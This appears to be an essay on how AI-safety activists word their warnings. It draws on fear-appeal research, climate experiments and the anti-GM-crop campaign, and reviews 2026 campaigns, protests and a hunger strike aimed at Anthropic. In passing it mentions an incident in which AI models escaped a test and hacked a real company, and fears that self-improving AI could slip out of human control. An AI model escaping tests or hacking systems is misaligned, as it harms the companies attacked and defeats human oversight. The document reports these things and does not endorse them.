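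People who feel threatened act to control the danger if they feel capable of it. If they feel helpless, they try to control their fear instead, and may deny the danger, avoid thinking about it or get annoyed with whoever is warning them.

A leaflet about bowel cancer may frighten a reader of 60, while a reader of 25 may decide that the disease is a problem for older people and throw the leaflet away. If the leaflet explains that a simple test can find the disease early and says where to get one, the older reader may book a test. If it only describes how people die, that reader may decide that cancer is a matter of luck and stop reading. PauseAI describes much the same reaction when it warns that fatalism keeps people from acting.

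People who design health campaigns often use the model, but in a 2012 review, Lucy Popova found no clear empirical support for its propositions.

### Fifty years of health warnings

The largest test of such theories is a meta-analysis, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), which pools results from 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The experiments date from 1962 to 2014, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015). In each one, some people received a frightening message and others received a milder one, a neutral one or none. The meta-analysis compared the two groups' attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

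On average the frightening messages worked, though the effect was modest. The groups differed by 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who got the frightening message moved further in the intended direction than about 61% of the comparison group.

The results support only part of Witte's model. Messages that told people they could act, or that acting would help, worked better than messages that did not. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no sign that messages without such a statement backfired. In 21 samples that included at least three levels of fear, the most frightening messages did no worse than the moderate ones.

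This is a problem for activists who think a gloomy message puts people off. But the researchers recorded whether a message contained an efficacy statement, not whether its readers felt able to act. Most smokers already know that quitting would help them, even if a leaflet doesn't mention it. People who read that AI may kill everyone usually don't know what they could do about it, so leaving out the efficacy statement could weaken a warning about AI more than one about smoking. Only 71 of the 248 samples measured how afraid people felt, so the meta-analysis also provides little evidence about what they thought and felt.

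The results from Tannenbaum and colleagues cast doubt on the idea, which Trippenbach and colleagues took from terror management theory, that reminders of death make people defensive. The theory predicts that people at first reason their way out of worrying about the reminder, so a message that mentions death should work better after a delay than immediately. Tannenbaum and colleagues did not find this pattern in the 89 samples, out of 248, in which the message mentioned death. Mentioning death also did not weaken messages that asked people to give up something that boosts their self-esteem, such as a tan. People may respond differently to the prospect of everyone dying than to the prospect of their own death from cancer, but nobody has shown this.

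Warnings also worked better when they stressed both how severe the harm was and the reader's own risk. They were more effective at getting people to do something once, such as get a vaccination, than something repeated, such as regular exercise. Fear may therefore help protest groups collect petition signatures more than it helps them keep volunteers.

*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute over whether fear appeals work. Opponents argue that frightening messages trigger defensive reactions and succeed only in rare cases. A smaller 2013 meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok found negative effects on some outcomes.

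Researchers measure what people do far less often than what they think. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved people's attitudes and intentions and made them more likely to pass the message on. Only one of the studies measured behaviour. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus, with or without a frightening element, and the same share of each group got vaccinated.

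### A test in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared 11 ways of getting people to care about climate change. The study ran from July 2022 to July 2023 and included 59,440 people in 63 countries. Behavioural scientists had proposed the interventions, each meant to take no more than about five minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one intervention or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

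Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies, such as carbon taxes, on scales from 0 to 100. They also said whether they would share a fact about climate change on social media. They could then have real trees planted by doing a dull task, searching pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second one. Each completed page paid for one tree, up to eight.

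One intervention was a text in what the researchers call a "doom and gloom" style. It told readers who worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas that "you are barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". Another, closer to a hopeful message, said there was still "a window of opportunity" and gave examples of people who had forced change by acting together, including protesters who got five American governors to build a charging network for electric cars. It also mentioned the recovery of the ozone layer, one of PauseAI's favourite examples.

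The doom text did best at getting people to share information, raising the proportion who were willing by 12.1% compared with the control group. It worked even on people who mostly doubted climate change. But it reduced the number of trees people planted, and it reduced support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate. Other texts did better at changing beliefs and policy support, though even the best raised beliefs by only 2.3 points and policy support by only 2.6.

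The sharing result fits Witte's model quite well, because the doom text had frightened people and the separate post they agreed to share gave them something easy to do about it. The post said that leaving meat and dairy out of two meals a day could cut food-related emissions by 60%, and called this "an easy way to fight" climate change.

The fall in tree planting might mean that the text made people feel helpless, since planting a few trees can look pointless to someone who has just read about flooded cities. But the interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five of the interventions increased tree planting, although the doom text was not one of them. About half of all participants completed all eight pages, so most were not paralysed by despair.

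The text about collective action raised policy support among people with a moderate or high belief in climate change, and raised belief even among some doubters. It did not increase tree planting, but neither did any other intervention before the adjustment for time. On this evidence, a hopeful message is the safer choice for a group seeking support for a law, while a gloomy one is better at getting people to share information.

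The experiment also gives activists a reason to distrust their intuition. The researchers asked behavioural scientists and members of the public to predict the results in the United States, and neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting. A later comparison, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, found that telling people their carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, although the US Environmental Protection Agency and the World Wildlife Fund both promote the method.

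### Hope that leads to action

Not all hope makes people act. Jennifer Marlon and colleagues (2019), in *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization*, surveyed Americans about why they felt hopeful or doubtful about climate change. Those with constructive hope, who thought that people could solve the problem, were more likely to support climate policies and take political action. Those with a more complacent hope, who expected God or nature to solve it without human help, were less likely to do so. The kind of doubt mattered too. People who doubted that others would do enough tended to be more engaged, while people who thought humans could do nothing tended to be less so.

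These are only correlations, and people may become hopeful because they have joined a campaign and met others who care. But the distinction may help explain why Johanna Roniger's hopeful article about AI did less to build support for a pause than the frightening one, since it could easily have encouraged complacent hope. Hall evidently thinks people have to do the work, though his religious optimism sounds like complacent hope.

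### Lessons from the protests against modified crops

In the late 1990s, European activists turned much of the public against genetically modified crops. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. From 1999 to 2002, the European Union in effect stopped approving new modified crops.

A researcher who had joined several AI protests spent 70 to 80 hours studying the history of this campaign for lessons, and surveyed six historians. The researcher spent only about ten more hours on research into social movements, and was less confident about what the history meant for AI.

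The main advice on messages was to talk less about risk and more about injustice. A slogan such as "10% chance of extinction is too high" describes a risk without giving people anyone to be angry with. The crop campaigners blamed Monsanto, a seed company they called "Monsatan", while AI protesters had tended to blame capitalism or an arms race. The researcher suggested pointing to the hypocrisy of executives who admit that AI could kill everyone and build it anyway, or to the unfairness of a few companies deciding for all of humanity.

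This message is angry rather than gloomy or hopeful, and closer to Holly Elmore's approach than to PauseAI's. The researcher acknowledged that it could alienate sympathetic staff inside AI companies, whereas crop campaigners had no allies at Monsanto to alienate.

The researcher also wanted AI groups to look for allies among artists, who had their own reasons to oppose the companies. PauseAI later failed to interest a large Facebook group of artists, which suggests that finding such allies is harder than it sounds.

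The message was only one cause of the campaign's success. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had made Europeans uneasy about food and biotechnology. Green parties were in government in several countries, and a country could ban a crop without waiting for a treaty. Shoppers could also act on their fear by refusing to buy the food. The British supermarket chain Iceland dropped genetically modified ingredients in March 1998, and the other big chains followed within about a year. Each victory gave people more reason to think their efforts worked. The researcher doubted that a boycott would have the same effect on AI, partly because the leading companies were not building their models for short-term profit.

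The scientific consensus is that modified crops are safe, so the campaign against them also shows that a message can win over much of a continent without being right about the danger.

### Taking one slogan apart

Techdirt's list of Stop AI slogans includes "Close OpenAI or We're All Gonna Die!" It is a good example of a gloomy message because it is so short. A hopeful version for a flyer might read: "We can stop superhuman AI, just as the world saved the ozone layer. Join us outside OpenAI for an hour on Friday, because AI like that could kill us all."

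| Part of Witte's model | Original slogan | Hopeful rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | "Die" | "kill" |
| Susceptibility | "We're All Gonna", a certainty that includes the reader | "could" and "us all", a possibility that includes the reader |
| Response efficacy | Implied by "or": closing OpenAI would save everyone | "We can stop superhuman AI", with a precedent |
| Self-efficacy | None | An hour on Friday at a named place |

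The original states the threat about as strongly as possible. The word "or" also offers a way out, but not a convincing one, because closing OpenAI would leave other companies building similar AI. Stop AI knows this, and in an invitation to one of its protests it demands that the government close every company building AGI. The biggest gap is self-efficacy, since a passer-by cannot close OpenAI.

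If the model is right, people who doubt the danger will ignore the slogan, and many of those who believe in the danger will try not to think about it. The slogan should work best on people who already think protest can succeed. That may suit a group looking for a few committed people, but it is a poor way to create new activists.

Stop AI did address efficacy. It said on its website, which Morgan quotes, that non-violent movements "can meet their goals quickly" when enough people cooperate. In its July 2025 press release, it cited a poll in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence. The invitation, which listed 23 people as going, gave the protest's location but did not explain how a protest would get OpenAI closed.

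The rewrite adds a precedent and a small, one-time task, the kind of request that worked best in the health experiments. But it is about four times as long and can't be chanted. It no longer demands that OpenAI close, so it loses most of the anger that the crop researcher recommended. "Could" is also much weaker than Stop AI's belief that the chance of extinction was above 99%.

The ozone precedent is also open to challenge. Manufacturers had substitutes for the damaging chemicals, whereas AI companies would have to give up the product they most want to build. Supporters who attend an event expecting a quick victory may not come again.

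The climate experiment suggests that adding the poll to the flyer, to show readers they are not alone, might achieve little. One of its interventions was to tell participants how many people in their country considered climate change an emergency. This had no effect on their beliefs, their support for policies or their willingness to share information.

A group can also build people's sense of efficacy without weakening its warning. *What we can do to prevent extinction by AI*, a draft guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins with the helplessness people feel and responds, "We are not powerless." It then says that "AI is on track to kill us all." Under Witte's model, this should work better than toning down the danger, because people who feel no threat have no reason to act.

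PauseAI relies more on conversation. Volunteers who follow its *Flyering Guide* may ask passers-by, "Do you want to know more about the dangers of AI?" They then acknowledge the person's existing worries and invite them to join. A volunteer can explain what someone might do and why it might work, which won't fit in a seven-word slogan.

### How far this applies to AI

The health experiments mostly concern threats that people can reduce by themselves. A smoker who quits is better off even if nobody else quits, but someone who protests against AI gains nothing unless many other people and several governments also act. Activists can easily persuade people that they can stand outside an office for an hour, but have a much harder time persuading them that this will help, and nobody can honestly promise that it will. Activists can still point to smaller successes, such as the Senate's vote to keep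 state AI laws.

For this reason, the finding that fear appeals don't backfire may not hold for AI. The finding that efficacy statements help is more likely to hold, since three earlier meta-analyses found the same thing. But the messages studied recommended things like cancer tests and condoms, not international treaties.

Climate change is a better comparison, but people doubt it less than they doubt the danger from AI. Participants in the 63-country experiment rated their belief in climate change at 85.7 out of 100 on average, and the doom text reduced policy support only among those who rated theirs below about 65. Most American voters in the 2026 poll did not think AI was likely to cause human extinction. If people who doubt that danger react as climate doubters did, a gloomy message could reduce support for the movement among much of the public.

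In Roniger's experiment, by contrast, fear increased support for a pause the most. Despite its limits, the experiment deserves more weight here than the climate results because it was about AI. The results may differ because many people who doubt climate change have heard the arguments for years and rejected them, often along party lines, while many who doubt that AI could kill everyone have hardly thought about it.

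Protesting outside an AI company every month for years has little in common with getting a tetanus jab or with a page of numbers. If fear works better for things people do once, a frightening slogan may bring someone to a first protest without giving them a reason to come to the tenth. Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer suggests that having friends in the movement would do more to bring them back.

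## The campaigns and protests of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 and warned that AI could soon kill everyone. Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate for the US Senate in Michigan, quickly responded to the warning. *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes his remark that most "tech geeks" don't resign because the technology they are building "could end humanity".

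A few days later, on 12 September, Coxon's former boss, the head of Anthropic, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He began with the benefits he expected from AI, such as cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, then listed dangers that included losing control of AI, bioterrorism and economic disruption. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the essay, according to Yildirim (2026) in *Politicians to Humanity*, and Altman said that safety was one reason OpenAI had put off selling shares to the public until the following year.

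Company leaders had talked about extinction for years while building AI as fast as they could, but in September they asked for a slower pace, partly because of recursive self-improvement (RSI). Scribner (2026) reported in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI said AI was doing more and more of the work of training new models. If people stopped guiding that work, the new models could become much harder to control.

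Politicians were mostly unmoved. President Trump called opposition to unrestrained AI development "a SICK conspiracy" that benefits only China, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should leave safety to the developers. Chinese officials dismissed Amodei's essay as fearmongering, since he had also argued that the United States must not fall behind China.

### What an activist's warning adds

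Altman and Amodei have already warned the public that AI could cause extinction, so a protester with a sign about it adds little. On 14 September, the digital rights group Fight for the Future, which campaigns against the use of AI in surveillance and war, suggested an alternative message in its statement *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). The group's director, Evan Greer, said that the industry cannot regulate itself and that lawmakers should listen to independent experts and the communities AI affects most. She wanted strict rules that hold companies accountable for harm they have already done and prevent future harm.

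Greer focuses mainly on everyday harms and mentions extinction only in passing, saying that unregulated AI threatens human rights and liberty, "if not humanity itself". People often give more weight to an admission that seems to hurt the speaker than to a boast, so it isn't necessarily inconsistent to believe executives about the danger after saying that nobody can trust them. But a warning can also help a company, for instance if it leads to rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Greer was alert to this, and asked for laws that would not entrench the biggest companies or undermine AI models that anyone can download.

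In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made a similar argument. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead may lose little from a slowdown that applies to everyone. Karpf thought people should take Amodei just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power.

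Activists can also speak more plainly than executives. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, a LessWrong post, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) complained about a television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject.

Saying that a better future is possible no longer sets activists apart from AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea in November that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argued that the danger depends on the choices of developers and governments. PauseAI also tells people that the outcome is not inevitable. But Amodei concludes that careful people should go on building AI, whereas PauseAI wants them to stop until it is safe.

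### The wording of the broad campaigns

Several campaigns in 2026 tried to unite people with different worries about AI. One was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which appeared in March. The Future of Life Institute lists it among its projects, and more than 40 organisations have endorsed it, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, ControlAI and PauseAI. Its stated purpose is to keep humans in charge of AI. This describes a good outcome rather than a threat, and it is broad enough to appeal to both an actor who fears a digital double and a campaigner who fears extinction.

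Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 presidential election. In August Jon Warnow, who co-founded the climate group 350.org, took over as director. The group trains volunteers to recruit and lead their own teams, mainly in states likely to vote early in the primaries, when candidates are still working out their positions. Its long-term goal is an international agreement not to develop superintelligence without strong scientific evidence that people can control it.

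Irreplaceable began in August. Its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). The group organised a national walkout on 20 October to demand a freeze on AI development. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* first listed 18 partners, including National Nurses United, Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, which campaigns on climate change. The group later added four more.

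Team Human relies on popular YouTube creators, who ask people to sign a statement calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety has promised to deliver the statement to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. In *#TeamHuman*, the organisers write that AI might be the best thing ever to happen to humanity but "could also be the last".

| Campaign | Extinction | Everyday harms | Hope |
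|---|---|---|---|
| Team Human | AI "could also be the last" thing that happens to humanity | Scams, deepfakes, artists who compete with copies of themselves, children growing up with algorithms | Countries limited nuclear weapons, saved the ozone layer and eradicated smallpox |
| Irreplaceable | "The people building AI say it could kill us all" | Stolen work, lost jobs, climate damage, surveillance | A million people marched for a nuclear freeze in 1982 |
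| Humans in Control | "we should not build AI we cannot control" | Jobs, data centers, child safety, scams | Volunteers can influence the next president, and AI can bring large benefits |

All three mention every kind of concern, but they give extinction different amounts of space. Team Human's list of questions starts with fake content on the internet and ends with killer robots and human extinction. Irreplaceable leaves the subject largely to insiders. It quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who thinks "ai might kill everyone". The campaign can then focus its own text on profit and power, and a nurse who joins the walkout doesn't have to defend a forecast. Humans in Control has the mildest wording, since "AI we cannot control" could mean anything from a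 faulty chatbot to a superintelligence.

Among the campaigns' hopeful examples, the defeat of smallpox is a weak precedent for a slowdown, because countries achieved it by spreading a useful technology rather than giving one up. The nuclear freeze movement is a closer precedent, since its marchers wanted rival powers to stop building something dangerous. Irreplaceable writes that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink", but they did not sign a treaty to eliminate a whole class of missiles until 1987, and a new Soviet leader was a major reason they did.

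Team Human is the most specific about what should happen next. It wants governments to track the specialised chips that AI companies need, as they already track the ingredients of nuclear weapons, and to set up an international watchdog. It also asks readers for something easy, a signature that takes a minute and goes to their own representative. The creators' reasons for signing are as mixed as the campaign's list of harms, and three of them, Jenny Hoyos, Lindsay Nikole and Joseph's Machines, don't mention extinction. Hoyos wants to fight misinformation, Nikole wants to protect the environment, and Joseph's Machines cites the incident in which AI models escaped a test and hacked a real company.

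### Whether to broaden the movement

Supporters of broad campaigns argue that a mass movement has to start from what people already feel. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that worrying about jobs or data centers does not mean people "don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. He expects Congress to pass laws on AI in any case, and thinks the organised groups that take part will decide what is in them. In his view, problems with jobs, surveillance and child safety share one cause, the unaccountable power of a few investors and executives, and that power also makes extinction more likely.

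McCoy wants the people AI has already harmed at the centre of the movement, because they will "fight the hardest". These people have mostly been absent so far. Transformer described the crowd at a San Francisco protest in March as mostly men and nearly all white. Yet a 2025 Seismic Foundation survey had found women over twice as concerned about AI as men.

John Sherman agrees with McCoy, though his own main fear is extinction. He thinks activists have to take "side roads" and should seek out anyone who worries about their children or about a data center behind the local school. Akshyae Singh, who trains video creators to talk about AI safety, thinks the danger is easy enough to explain but experts make it unintelligible. If Singh is right, activists could win over ordinary people with a clearer warning about extinction and would have less need to appeal to other worries.

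Anton Leicht fears that a movement that takes up everybody's complaints will become an "omnicause" and that any law it wins will leave out extinction. He thinks the movement's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy popular campaign could damage both. Transformer replies that extinction ranks last among the public's concerns, so it may need a coalition to get on the agenda. But an issue can get on the agenda without mass support. ControlAI, for example, won over British lawmakers mainly by meeting them.

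Some of what happened in the autumn supports Leicht. At the San Francisco walkout, KQED reported signs with slogans such as "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and others objecting to data centers' water use. WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026) listed the expected subjects of the Boston event as jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety. Irreplaceable's website mentioned extinction, but the subject seems to have been less prominent at the protests.

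Journalists can also drop the subject of extinction. *The people fighting back against an AI future*, an October article in the British magazine Huck, opens with Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer who has put her astrophysics studies on hold because she believes AI could cause extinction within two years. She cries about it a few times a week but thinks there is still time to change course. A few paragraphs later, the writer says "Forget killer robots" and turns to unemployment.

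Yet the walkout's demand was still a freeze, which would reduce the risk of extinction whatever people's reasons for wanting it. Transformer says the climate movement holds together, despite many internal disagreements, because its members share the goal of slowing and then reversing global warming. Slowing AI could be a similar shared goal for nurses, artists and people who fear superintelligence.

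The coalition would be harder to hold together if Congress offered it less than a freeze, such as limits on data centers' water use and new protections for workers. Climate groups and unions might reasonably accept, leaving the people who fear extinction with a smaller movement and no pause. Humans in Control and Team Human are partly protected against this because their goals include a condition about superintelligence.

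### The protest at Anthropic's listing

Other activists focused on a single issue, recursive self-improvement (RSI). In late September, writing for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) called for immediate limits on it in *We must pressure AI companies*. On 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading in the largest stock-market listing ever, a new campaign called Ban RSI rallied outside the company's San Francisco headquarters. The campaign wrote in its invitation, *Their IPO. Our lives*, that Anthropic's actions "pose an existential risk to humanity" and that the company was "getting rich gambling with our lives".

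Most of the evidence on that invitation came from Anthropic. Ban RSI quoted the company's prospectus for investors, in which Anthropic wrote that each version of its Claude model "assists in building the next" and acknowledged concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Ban RSI printed these passages near the company's revenue, which had grown from $41 million in 2023 to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The activists used this pairing to draw a conclusion that Anthropic had not drawn. Their message was gloomy and angry, with little about everyday harms, but it offered a ban as an alternative.

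More than 100 people came, including Coxon. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that their concerns ranged from a financial bubble to companies doing their research with AI they cannot control. Pho's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026) reports that police arrested four people, including Guido Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors. Members of Stop AI stayed with their signs after most of the crowd had left.

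Tadepalli (2026), who took part in the protest, found it energetic and well attended but "way too friendly to Anthropic" in *The pro-Anthropic protest*. Some signs were inside jokes, such as "What did METR see?", a reference to an organisation that tests AI models. Another expressed disappointment in the company with the words "You said you wouldn't push the frontier". One speaker shouted "shut it down!" to cheers, then took the microphone back to explain that this meant only recursive self-improvement (RSI). Tadepalli worried that a reporter would see a petty quarrel among insiders rather than an emergency.

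The speaker's correction was accurate, since the campaign wanted to ban one practice, not close the company. The signs are a better example of the problem, because a passer-by could not have understood them. But they may have been meant for Anthropic's employees, some of whom share the protesters' fears. Tadepalli considered this possibility and answered it with a story from a 2022 strike by University of California graduate students. Many strikers liked their professors and feared upsetting them, but the organisers did not soften their demands. The professors Tadepalli spoke to understood that it wasn't personal.

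The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a ban on RSI would stop some of Anthropic's staff from doing their research, while the strikers did not ask professors to give up theirs. Tadepalli advises attacking the company forcefully but not its employees' characters. That is still milder than Holly Elmore's approach, and PauseAI's rule against attacking people's character would allow it.

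Ban RSI no longer opens by mentioning Anthropic's money in *Sacramento rally, Monday, Dec 7*, its invitation to the California State Capitol. It writes instead that "AI companies use AI to build better AI" and that runaway self-improvement "endangers humanity". The new wording suits an appeal to lawmakers, who can regulate a whole industry, but it gives readers less reason to be angry.

### A hunger strike for a warning label

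On 23 November Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic. He listed eight conditions and promised to end the strike if any of them was met. Several were enormous, such as a ratified treaty to halt AI research. Another was that Anthropic stop developing AI and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Others had nothing to do with Anthropic, including a collapse of civil infrastructure lasting more than 72 hours and a decline in his own health beyond limits he had set.

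The hunger striker's easiest condition for Anthropic to meet was putting a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. According to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026), he wanted the warning to explain instrumental convergence and how long researchers have discussed extinction, and to mention the Hugging Face incident.

Anthropic had already given investors a similar warning in its prospectus, and Callender wanted its customers to see one too. His heading is gloomy but cautious, since "might" makes it a much weaker claim than "We're All Gonna Die". As a fear appeal, though, the label has the same weakness as many of Stop AI's slogans, because a customer who stops using Claude hardly reduces the risk of extinction. Callender gave his own supporters more to do, asking Californians to phone the governor's office and press for a special legislative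 session on RSI.

A hunger striker also suffers for his warning, unlike an executive who writes an essay. That makes it hard to accuse Callender of exaggerating for profit. The strike shows that he is sincere but doesn't show that his warning is correct.

Few other activists have gone as far as Callender. A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four-day fast, and Davis (2026) reports in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* that several people skipped their Thanksgiving meal in solidarity. On 2 December, the tenth day of the strike, Pho (2026) described in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* a gap between how urgent AI-safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. Some advocates may think that calling a senator will do more good than fasting. If Anthropic agrees to the label, Callender plans to make the same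 demand of OpenAI.

### Turnout, signatures and press coverage

The executives' warnings did not immediately lead to large protests. Five days after Amodei's essay, about two dozen people attended a Stop the AI Race rally outside a technology conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). The March protest of the same name had drawn somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

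| Date | Protest | Place | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September | Stop the AI Race | Technology conference, San Francisco | About two dozen |
| 20 October | Freeze AI walkout | OpenAI, San Francisco | About two dozen |
| 20 October | Freeze AI walkout | SUNY Purchase, New York State | Dozens |
| 19 November | Ban RSI | Anthropic, San Francisco | More than 100 |
| 19 November | Protest against Anthropic's listing | Times Square, New York | Several dozen |

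The figure for SUNY Purchase, a public college, comes from News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). In San Francisco, the protest about extinction drew about four times as many people as the walkout, which had a broader message. But the two events differed in much more than their messages. Ban RSI had a famous whistleblower, and it had a record-breaking stock-market listing to protest against. The walkout was spread over 50 cities and campuses. Nobody seems to have published a national count, but if two dozen people had come to each site, the total would have been 1,200, far more than protested at Anthropic.

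The protests of 19 November seem to allow a fairer comparison, because activists in two cities protested against the same company on the same day. In New York, several dozen people gathered outside the Nasdaq stock exchange, according to the photographer Pak (2026) in *Protestors against Anthropic IPO arrested after rally in Times Square*. Speakers there talked about the environment, health care and the military's use of Anthropic's AI in the war against Iran. The organisers also warned that pension funds would lose money when the AI bubble burst, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO*. The everyday-harms message again drew the smaller crowd. But Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco, and AI-safety activists have organised there for years, so Ban RSI might have drawn more people there with almost any message.

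Signatures are no easier to interpret. Team Human advertises that its creators have more than 300 million subscribers, but that is the size of their audience, not the number of signatures. Many viewers follow several of the channels, so the number of different people is smaller. Mark Rober alone accounts for about 83 million. Neither Team Human nor Irreplaceable seems to have published a count of signatures, and even a large count might reflect Rober's popularity more than the wording of the statement. There also seem to be no public figures for the presentations that Humans in Control planned for 14 November, and the group has said it is too early to judge its progress.

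Ban RSI received the most prominent coverage. It lists reports by seven news organisations, including the New York Times, the Guardian and the Wall Street Journal, on a protest that Tadepalli says the organisers planned only a couple of days ahead. But financial reporters were already covering Anthropic that day, and the Wall Street Journal's item was about Coxon's arrival. AFP put the protesters' words "We don't want to die" in its headline. An editor may choose such a line because it attracts readers, whether or not it persuades them.
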